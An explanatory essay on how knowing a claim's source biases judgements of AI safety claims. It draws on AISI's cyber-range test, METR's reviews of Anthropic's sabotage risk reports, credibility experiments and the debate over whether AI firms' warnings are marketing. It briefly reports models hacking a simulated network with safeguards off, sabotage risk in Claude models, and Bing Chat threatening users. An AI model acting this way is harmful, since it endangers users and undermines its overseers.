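# Source bias in judging AI safety claims, and how to reduce it

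## What source bias is and how it can enter a review

An AI safety claim is a statement about what an AI system can do, how it may cause harm, or how well its safeguards prevent that harm. People who assess these claims usually know who made them. The source may be a company with a product to sell, a government institute, a famous professor or an unknown writer on a forum, and readers take the name into account whether or not they mean to. Knowing the source can improve their judgment of a claim, because some sources are more reliable than others, but it can also distort that judgment.

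Source bias occurs when knowing who made a claim changes a reviewer's verdict more than the source's reliability justifies, or changes how the reviewer reads evidence that doesn't depend on the source. A source discount is any lowering of belief in a claim because of who made it, justified or not, so not every discount is a bias. Source bias can also make a verdict too favorable, for example when the source is famous.

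The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), announced on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models took control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run and without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The result comes with conditions, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several of them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

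If the same text, with the same numbers and conditions, had come out under OpenAI's name, some readers would take it for advertising, since a model that can break into hardened networks is also an impressive product. Others would take it for an admission against the company's interest and believe it more. Under the name of a firm that sells network defences, it would look like a sales pitch, and under a pseudonym on a forum, many people would never open it. Something similar happened in September, when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity risk, as the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. It was the first model to reach that level under the company's own rules.

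### Kinds of claim and who makes them

The Zero Energy result is a capability measurement: it records what a model did on a defined test. Companies publish such measurements of their own models, and so do outside evaluators and government institutes. For instance, the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own set of hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on the easy tasks, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% against 17% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any task in the top "Elite" class.

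Warnings go further and state what harm may follow. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, issued one based on the AISI test. According to Help Net Security, he wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations", though he added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. Warnings usually come from governments, academics and nonprofits, and sometimes from company leaders. Every warning involves an inference from what somebody has observed to what may happen, and the reader has to judge that inference as well as the observation.

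An assurance is a claim that a system is safe enough. Its most developed form is the safety case, which AISI describes as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting of training or use. Developers make most assurances, because they hold the evidence. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models was "very low but not negligible". The evaluation organisation METR examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

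Theoretical arguments, finally, rest more on reasoning than on data, and academics and forum authors write many of them. In 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, posted one on the forum LessWrong about how much AI can speed up a company's research. One step in the argument is that faster coding can raise output only so far if the other work is a strict bottleneck. A commenter gave the example of a team that spends half its time on other work and so can at most double its output, however fast the coding gets. Readers can check this arithmetic themselves. Kwa also wrote that colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

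### When outsiders cannot look inside

Knowing who wrote an argument like Kwa's adds little, because everything that supports the conclusion is on the page. The Zero Energy result is harder to check. AISI published a technical report, but ordinary readers cannot repeat the test because they have no access to the models with their safeguards off. When a company gives an assurance about its own systems, readers may not even have the whole text.

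For example, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published a redacted one (METR, 2026). METR had still more non-public material for a different report, on the risks of AI automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that the public version lacks, and a confidential supplement with an internal review, some results of internal monitoring and the questions from a staff survey. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. A reader who has only the public version, without the survey questions, is poorly placed to reach or dispute that judgement.

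So the public reader still has to rely on trust, though trusting METR instead of Anthropic may well be an improvement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions it flags, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Nobody outside can check that statement. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the everyday example of a patient who accepts a doctor's recommendation without first reviewing the literature. The less a reader can inspect, the more they have to rely on who is making the claim.

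### Where the source can act

A source's name can affect what a reviewer reads, how they rate the methods, and how strongly they believe the conclusion.

Source bias can enter a review when the reviewer chooses what to read, before judging any claim. Nobody can read everything, and choosing papers by author saves time. But skipping a paper is not a judgement of its claim, and a reviewer who always skips unknown authors never finds out how often those authors were right.

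To rate the methods, a reviewer has to judge, for example, whether AISI's twenty attempts were enough, whether the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol was fair, and how badly the router fault damages the result. If the paper describes its methods in full, the answers do not depend on who wrote it. A reviewer who would call the router fault fatal in an OpenAI paper but minor in an AISI paper would be wrong in one of the two cases.

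A paper never includes everything that bears on whether its conclusion is true. The authors may have left out other tests they ran, recorded the data carelessly, or been ready to publish only if the models succeeded. A source's incentives and past record are evidence about all of this. A reader can therefore accept every method in a paper and still reasonably have less confidence in its conclusion when it comes from an interested source, meaning one that gains or loses money, influence or standing depending on whether people believe the claim. Probability theory offers a way to work out how much less confident the reader should be.

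All this assumes that reviewers can see the methods in full. When a company withholds the survey questions or the monitoring results, reviewers have to rate its methods partly by guessing what it withheld, and they can reasonably consider the source when they guess.

A claim can also change how much people trust its source. Collins and colleagues found in experiments that people revise their trust in a source according to how expected its claim is. A reader who is sure that AI models cannot break into hardened networks may therefore trust AISI less after the Zero Energy announcement, without having examined any of the runs, and still trust it less when reading its next publication.

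### What labels do to identical content

Giving people the same text under different names separates the effect of the name from the effect of the text. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, did this with Yale undergraduates, who read a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions. One question was whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students saw that article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it attributed to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 93.7% of the students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1.3% had rated *Pravda* trustworthy. Every article had a version for and a version against, built from essentially the same facts, and the experimenters rotated the names so that each source appeared on both.

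Of the 223 students who supplied data, 61 attended all three sessions, which gave 244 readings for the main analysis. When an article carried a trusted name, the net share of readings that moved the student's opinion towards it was 23.0%, compared with 6.6% when it carried a distrusted name. For the submarine article, the figures were 36% and zero. Students learned about the same amount either way. They answered about 3.4 of four factual questions correctly under trusted names and 3.3 under distrusted ones.

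Their ratings of the articles differed too. Among students who already agreed with an article's position, 71.7% thought that the facts presented justified the conclusion if the source was trusted, and 51.2% if it was not. Among the other students, the figures were 50.0% and 36.7%. The facts presented were the same in both cases, so *Pravda*'s unreliability, however great, cannot excuse this difference. Fairness ratings also tended to be lower for distrusted sources, but that is harder to condemn, because whether an author has given both sides depends partly on what the article leaves out, and a reader of *Pravda* has reason to wonder about that.

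Four weeks later the gap in opinion had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of roughly 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggested that this "sleeper effect" occurred because students still remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. Even a justified discount that a reader applies when reading a claim may therefore have worn off by the time the claim comes up in a meeting. No group read the articles without a name, so the experiment could not show whether Oppenheimer's name raised belief or *Pravda*'s lowered it. The students were also a "captive audience" who had to read whatever was in the booklet, so the experiment did not test how sources affect what people choose to read.

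In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen compared the influence of party endorsement with that of policy content. Strongly partisan students read an invented newspaper report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, full medical insurance and college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, with a lifetime limit of a year and a half. The report also stated either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. The generosity of the plan had no comparable effect.

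The students could tell the plans apart. In a follow-up, liberals who saw no party label preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. With labels, they preferred a harsh Democratic plan to a generous Republican one, by 5.00 to 3.20. When Cohen asked the students in the first study what had shaped their opinion, they rated the details of the plan (5.71 out of 7) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) far above what a typical Democrat or Republican believes (3.25). Skimming doesn't seem to explain the result, since in a later study readers who saw labels remembered about as many details as those who did not. A reviewer's sincere statement that the author's name made no difference is therefore weak evidence that it made none.

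One variation in Cohen's fourth study is especially similar to reviewing. Liberal students read a defence of a job-training programme based either on general economic and ethical principles or on scientific evidence that it worked. Some were also told that Democrats opposed the programme. These students rated the general arguments weak, while students who weren't told rated them strong. Both groups rated the scientific evidence equally strong. Learning that Democrats opposed the programme turned students against it whichever defence they read, but lowered their ratings of only the general arguments, which left room for interpretation.

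These results do not transfer directly to factual claims. Support for a welfare plan depends partly on values, and a party's position gives real information about those. The four main studies were also small, with 31 to 79 participants each. Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, have since run two much larger experiments, published as *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026). Information about the policy weakened the influence of party labels, but effortful thinking alone did not. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that the strength of the effect varied by issue. If the same holds for AI safety claims, a full account of the methods will help a reviewer more than resolving to think hard.

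In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two passages of impressive-sounding nonsense with no content to check, one credited to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru. On a seven-point credibility scale, participants rated the scientist's passage 0.70 points higher on average. About 76% rated it at or above the midpoint, against 55% for the guru's. The scientist's passage was rated higher in every country, though the gap was smaller among religious people. The team had predicted no overall difference. The name "Einstein effect" refers to people accepting that E = mc² because Einstein said so, without understanding the equation.

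These participants may not have been biased. Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that when people can't judge a claim by analysing it, it can be rational to suspend judgement or rely on what they know about the source, and the median answer was the midpoint. Participants also had nothing to gain from being right. The photographs and backgrounds differed along with the professions, so the effect may not come from the word "scientist" alone. Still, a layperson who reads a technical assurance about an AI system is in much the same position as these participants, and would have trouble telling a sound assurance from an empty one from the same source.

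A warning about a source can also change how people engage with it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had first read a strong message that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more. Every conversation was different, so the study did not compare reactions to identical texts, but it suggests that suspicion can lead people to argue against what they read, which is a larger change than trusting the conclusion a little less.

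### Peer review and blinding

Much of the formal judging of scientific claims happens in peer review, where a journal or conference asks specialists to assess a manuscript before deciding whether to publish it. The journal or conference can control which names the specialists see.

In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names, but authors do not see the reviewers'. Reviewers can then criticise without fear of reprisal, but they can also see the authors' reputation and employer.

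In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. But reviewers may still be able to tell who wrote a paper from its text, and they almost always can when a company describes tests on its own unreleased model.

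## The view that a claim should be judged apart from its source

Double-blind review applies a more general view that readers should judge a claim by its evidence and reasoning, regardless of who made it. People who hold this view can accept that some sources are more honest than others. But they think that a source's motives don't settle whether a claim is true, and that readers who start with the motives often never get to the evidence.

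### Motive and truth

Logicians call it an ad hominem fallacy (Latin for "to the person") to reject an argument because of something about the arguer, such as a bad character or a financial interest. The genetic fallacy is broader and means judging a belief by how it arose instead of by the reasons for it. Suppose a company that sells network defences warns that AI models can break into hospitals' networks. The sales motive may explain why the company spoke up, but it doesn't change how secure those networks are.

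Goble (2026), in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*, applies this view to events in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for stronger oversight or a slower pace. The investor Michael Burry dismissed their warnings as "hype and puffery". Goble grants that Burry may be right about their motive, but replies that "a real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist."

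Motives are also easy to read in opposite ways. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* ("p(doom)" is a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe), two sceptics about such catastrophes observe that the people building AI often express the most extreme concern about it. Some commentators treat this as a reason to take the concern very seriously, and others as a sign that the companies want an excuse to spend less. The sceptics complain that such speculation has "overshadowed the necessary and careful parsing of the risk itself".

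The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), accepted the logical point but limited its scope. Many arguments conclude that a claim is probably true because the arguer is in a position to know and says so. The arguer's honesty is then a premise, even if unstated, and an interest in the outcome is relevant to it. METR's statement that its redactions hid nothing else important depends on such a premise, whereas Thomas Kwa's point about bottlenecks in AI research does not, because readers can do the arithmetic.

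Even when an attack on the arguer's interests is relevant, it can only remove support for the claim. If a company's word was the only reason to believe that its model is safe, a reader who stops trusting the company has the same evidence as before it spoke, and has not learned that the model is dangerous.

### Drazen's "Believe the data"

Doctors have argued about this for longer than AI researchers have. In 2012 Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote the editorial "Believe the data" in response to a trial in which physicians trusted industry-funded studies less than equally rigorous government-funded ones. According to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012), he wanted doctors to base their decisions on "the quality of the information conveyed in the full study report".

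Drazen pointed out that drug companies are not the only ones with a stake in the results. Researchers with government funding also have "substantial incentives, including academic promotion and recognition", to produce studies that change medical practice. A reader who ignored every interested source would therefore have little left to read. The incentives may still differ in strength, since a company with a billion-dollar drug may well have more at stake than a professor hoping for promotion.

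His better argument is about study design. If investigators assign patients to treatments at random, keep patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, and choose the main outcome measure in advance, an investigator who badly wants a particular result has fewer ways to get it. A reader who has checked the design has therefore already dealt with much of the worry about the sponsor.

That only works with the "full study report", and with some assurance that no other trials went unreported. Since 2005, leading medical journals, including Drazen's, have required investigators to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients. An AI company can usually run ten tests and publish only the one it likes, without outsiders knowing about the other nine. "Believe the data" is therefore harder advice to follow for AI safety claims than for drug trials, though it still applies to whatever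 a company publishes in full.

### Alexander's case against the "corporate plot"

In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published "AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot" on Astral Codex Ten, in response to commentators who think AI companies warn of extinction for commercial reasons. Some say the warnings are hype, since a model clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough for office work. Others say the warnings distract from nearer harms such as plagiarism and water use, or that the companies want regulation that only large firms can survive. Alexander calls all these explanations "clearly false" and gives three arguments.

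Alexander begins with experts outside the companies. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers, whom he describes as mostly academics. More than half put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. Alexander adds Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton. He also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, which could have cost him $2 million in equity.

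The survey is good evidence that worry is common outside the companies. When Grace's team polled 2,778 researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Alexander also claims that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders are, but he doesn't give the figure for company staff that this comparison needs. The people who resigned can't be used to estimate one, because many of them left over this issue.

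Critics also dispute that the outsiders are independent. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan opinion column, charges that Anthropic's investors pay for much of the movement that warns about AI. One of its examples is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Coxon had held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor. The first three accounts to amplify the resignation belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund connected with another investor, Jaan Tallinn. The column also quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, as saying that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

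These ties are a reason not to count every advocacy group as an independent source. The researchers in Grace's survey don't have these ties, and the ties could also have an innocent explanation. Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so he may have funded both the company and its critics because he was already worried.

Alexander's own list includes Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and isn't worried. Alexander remarks in brackets that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. A reader who ignores LeCun because of that is using the same reasoning that Alexander objects to when critics apply it to Amodei.

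Some leaders of AI companies discussed the dangers of superhuman AI before they ran those companies. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, took part in a written debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a statement also quoted in the newsletter Platformer. Elon Musk was giving similar warnings in 2014, before he had any AI business.

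This is strong evidence against the idea that these men invented the danger to sell a product, and it is strongest for Amodei, because Altman's statement came so soon before his company was founded. It is weaker evidence about what they choose to emphasise now, because a person can sincerely hold a belief for thirteen years and still mention it more often when it is useful. *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, complains that Altman spoke of "existential risk" in 2023 and has since moved on to jobs and cybersecurity. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, notes that Amodei and Altman both softened their warnings about jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public.

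Alexander's last argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and there is reasonable evidence for this. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, has complained that Amodei's warnings turn the public against AI and make it harder to build data centres. Anthropic itself planned to list the backlash against AI as a risk in the documents for its share sale, according to a CNBC report that Townhall cites. And if fear raised share prices, executives about to sell shares would have little reason to soften their warnings. The newsletter writer thezvi adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their own employees from talking about extinction, which they would not do if they were running such a campaign. This point is weaker, since a company that used danger in its marketing would still want to control the message.

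On the other side, Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings advertise the technology's power. The Straits Times columnist explains how this could work by citing studies going back to the 1940s, which found that speakers persuade better when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially with educated or sceptical audiences. The column's example is GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous and later released, and the only result was more curiosity about the company. However, admitting a weakness helps most when the speaker can then outweigh it, and few customers would think better software outweighs extinction. The marketing theory also fits a warning about one impressive model much better than a call to slow the whole industry down. These objections make a deliberate marketing plot unlikely but don't rule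 it out, since a company could adopt an unwise plan.

Alexander's appeals to independent experts and to the leaders' early warnings are also arguments from the source. He uses them to show that the people giving the warnings are independent, or were sincere before they had anything to gain. This is a good reply to a suspicion about motives, but Amodei could have been sincere in 2013 and wrong. The survey is some evidence of the danger, because the respondents know the technology, though knowing how to build AI systems is not the same as knowing how to forecast their effects on the world. A reader whom Alexander fully convinces has good reason to stop calling the warnings marketing, but still needs to examine the case for the danger itself.

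### Objections to the claim and objections to the claimants

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took objections from the press, set aside who had made them, and rewrote them as premises and conclusions. One of these, which they call the Distraction Argument, concludes that talk about existential risk (by which they mean mainly the risk of human extinction) distracts from the harms that AI causes today. It starts from the premises that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards the future, and draws politicians towards laws about future AI.

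The team doubts the premises. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. More investment could also fund work on both present and future harms. Executives signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk, but so did academics, politicians and others who don't share their interests.

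The Distraction Argument is about the effects of discussing extinction, so even if it is sound, AI could still be a real threat to humanity. Similarly, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru's doubts about people who switch from praising AI to warning of it are objections to those people, not to their claims. In a 2024 interview, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to the discussion itself, saying that talk of extinction draws attention from more important things. She also addressed whether the danger is real, saying she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

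Risto Uuk, a member of the team, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. His employer doesn't affect the logical point, since anyone can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. It matters a little for the claim that no evidence links talk of extinction to investment, because readers have to rely on how thoroughly the team searched.

People can disagree about AI risk for many reasons besides their motives. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast for *Why They Disagree*. The extracted reasoning included 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do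 now, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

Such arguments are hard to judge apart from the speaker. Across all topics, 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, which the models had to fill in on the assumption that the speaker was being coherent. Nobody can yet check the forecasts either. A listener who can't assess LeCun's reasons for expecting gradual progress has to decide how far to trust his judgement, so Walton's qualification applies to much of this debate.

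Alexander ran into the same difficulty in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, where he promised to answer the psychologist's arguments first and attack his conduct afterwards. Pinker had objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate up to superintelligence. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still. But he added, in the part reserved for arguments, that Pinker had been doubting further progress since 2019. A poor record is fair evidence against a person's next forecast, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about what intelligence is.

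### Amodei and Sacks on trust

In August 2026, motives came up in a public exchange between Amodei and Sacks. It began when Baker made his complaint about Amodei on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Baker also said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Outsiders have only these conflicting accounts to judge by.

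Amodei replied on X on 15 August. He denied that his warnings were the main cause of the public's hostility and called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that ordinary people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". According to Ma, Amodei thought this distrust was decades old and that advertising could not fix it, since people would see an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer as deceptive. He said that "actually curing cancer" would work, and that until then his company would be honest about the risks.

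Sacks answered two days later, noting that Amodei had not addressed Baker's story (The Indian Express, 2026). He argued that regulation often exists because rich industry groups persuaded the government to write the rules they wanted. He also predicted that a regulator, "a DMV for AI" (after the American offices that license drivers), would keep new models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China.

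Those predictions are about a policy, so Kahn could dispute them without discussing anyone's sincerity. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that some of China's AI laws are already stricter than America's. Amodei's reply on regulation can be checked too. He said that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt smaller companies or less capable models, and anyone can read the proposals to see whether they do.

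If Amodei is right that people distrust every large institution, their distrust of AI warnings is little evidence of whether the warnings are true, because they would doubt almost anything a company told them. Sacks's suspicion is more specific because it concerns one company and the rules that would benefit it, so pointing to a general crisis of trust doesn't answer it. Amodei's remedy also depends on people judging claims by their source. Curing cancer would improve AI companies' reputation, but it would be no evidence about whether a future model might escape human control. It could make people more likely to believe the companies' warnings only if they let that reputation count.

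## The view that interested sources should be discounted

Readers who discount an interested source treat its word as weaker evidence, because it might well have said the same thing if the claim were false. They needn't think the source is wrong.

### What AI companies gain from alarm

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules, or the agency that enforces them, to its own advantage. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had written in an essay that companies like his are growing powerful systems they don't fully understand.

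In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) drew on years of weighing corporate spin to judge that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", and he called Sacks's charge convenient for the White House and some other AI companies. This is one reporter's impression, and sincerity wouldn't remove Clark and Amodei's interest. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, agrees that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried but thinks the company benefits from how it frames the problem.

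*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026, examined what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the companies sold shares to the public. He added that companies that look like the safest bet can build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from military AI systems that already kill people. Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US agency that tests AI models. He noted that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the agency, and wanted to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators.

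Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is the better reply, because the company gives something up whatever its motive. The critics described incentives, but none of them pointed to a particular warning that a company had exaggerated for investors. Not all of them think the danger is imaginary. Daniel Kokotajlo, who fears AI-assisted bioweapons and worse, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk serves to drain off political will that could have led to real action.

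A slowdown could also help whichever company is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm from AI more likely. But Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle", since only rich, established firms could comply easily.

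How companies respond to proposed rules is better evidence of what they want than analysts' opinions are. The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, an early version of the charge from June 2023, reports that Altman told a Senate panel that government regulation would be "critical". Days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if its AI rules were too strict, and after a backlash he wrote that it had no plans to leave. This is consistent with a company wanting only rules it chooses, but a person can favour regulation and still honestly dislike a particular law.

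Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is harder to fit to the charge of regulatory capture. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi attacks a leaked bill that the company had sent to congressional offices, because it would override state laws without putting a very strong federal standard in their place. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft left out some of what the company wants and that it would rewrite the part on state laws. A weak bill would be of little use to a company that wanted heavy rules to crush newcomers, but it would suit one that wanted to escape heavy rules itself. "Regulatory capture" can mean either strategy, and they give a company opposite reasons to talk about danger.

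### What companies gain from playing risk down

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that industries facing regulation usually profit from denying risks and delaying action. They cite the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies promoted biased science that cast doubt on the harm and then complained that there wasn't enough evidence to act. Casper and colleagues think some calls for "evidence-based AI policy" work the same way, by setting a standard of proof that nobody can meet for a danger that hasn't happened yet.

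To show how alike the arguments sound, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the identifying words removed and ask readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed an AI bill in California. The three are hard to tell apart. But an honest doubter would use the same words, so the similarity doesn't show whether the letter's writers were honest. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for more evidence as one group.

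Casper and colleagues offer more concrete evidence from a 2024 article calling for science- and evidence-based AI policy. Five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues also give an example of a company staying silent about a safety problem. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its cause, though other developers could have learned from one.

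### Which way the interest runs

If AI companies gain from alarm, readers should give less weight to their warnings and more to their assurances that a model is harmless. If they gain from calm, the reverse is true. A reader who cites the tobacco industry to dismiss a company's assurances and regulatory capture to dismiss its warnings has ruled out treating anything the company says about safety as evidence.

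The two charges can still both be right about different claims. A company may profit when people believe that AI in general will soon be dangerously powerful, and lose when they believe that its present chatbot harms children. The effect of a claim also depends on its audience. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra may impress a customer who wants a capable model and worry an insurer. So the reader has to work out which way the company's interest runs for each claim, and can't infer it just from knowing that the source is a company.

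Critics of the warnings have interests as well. Jensen Huang, who told President Trump in a phone call that he agreed there had been too much alarm about AI, heads Nvidia, which sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. Yann LeCun, who has attacked particular reports of AI risk, runs an AI company. Sacks is a venture capitalist. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying of the fears about AI in September 2026, "I think this is becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies and opposed a system of government approval. The American Conservative asks "Cui bono?" (who benefits?) of Amodei, and the same question applies to Huang, LeCun and Sacks.

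Asking who benefits from a claim is only a way to estimate how likely the source would have been to make it if it were false. It is an imperfect guide, since people with a great deal at stake may be unable to get away with lying about a fact that anyone can look up, and people with nothing at stake may repeat rumours.

### How much to discount

Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief after new evidence, turns that question into a calculation. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

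odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 means the report is equally likely either way, so it is not evidence for or against the claim.

Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.20 to the claim that a certain AI model can break into a certain kind of network without help. The odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. A disinterested source investigates and confirms the claim. It would do so with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds rise to 2.25, a probability of 0.69. Now suppose the source gains when people believe the claim. It would still confirm the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true, but with probability 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and the reader's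 probability rises to 0.27.

Then somebody runs an independent check, which succeeds with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. A success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 16, which multiplies the odds in both cases. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.

| Source that says "yes" | "Yes" if true | "Yes" if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report | Belief after the check |
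|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Gains from "yes" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Loses from "yes" | 0.5 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

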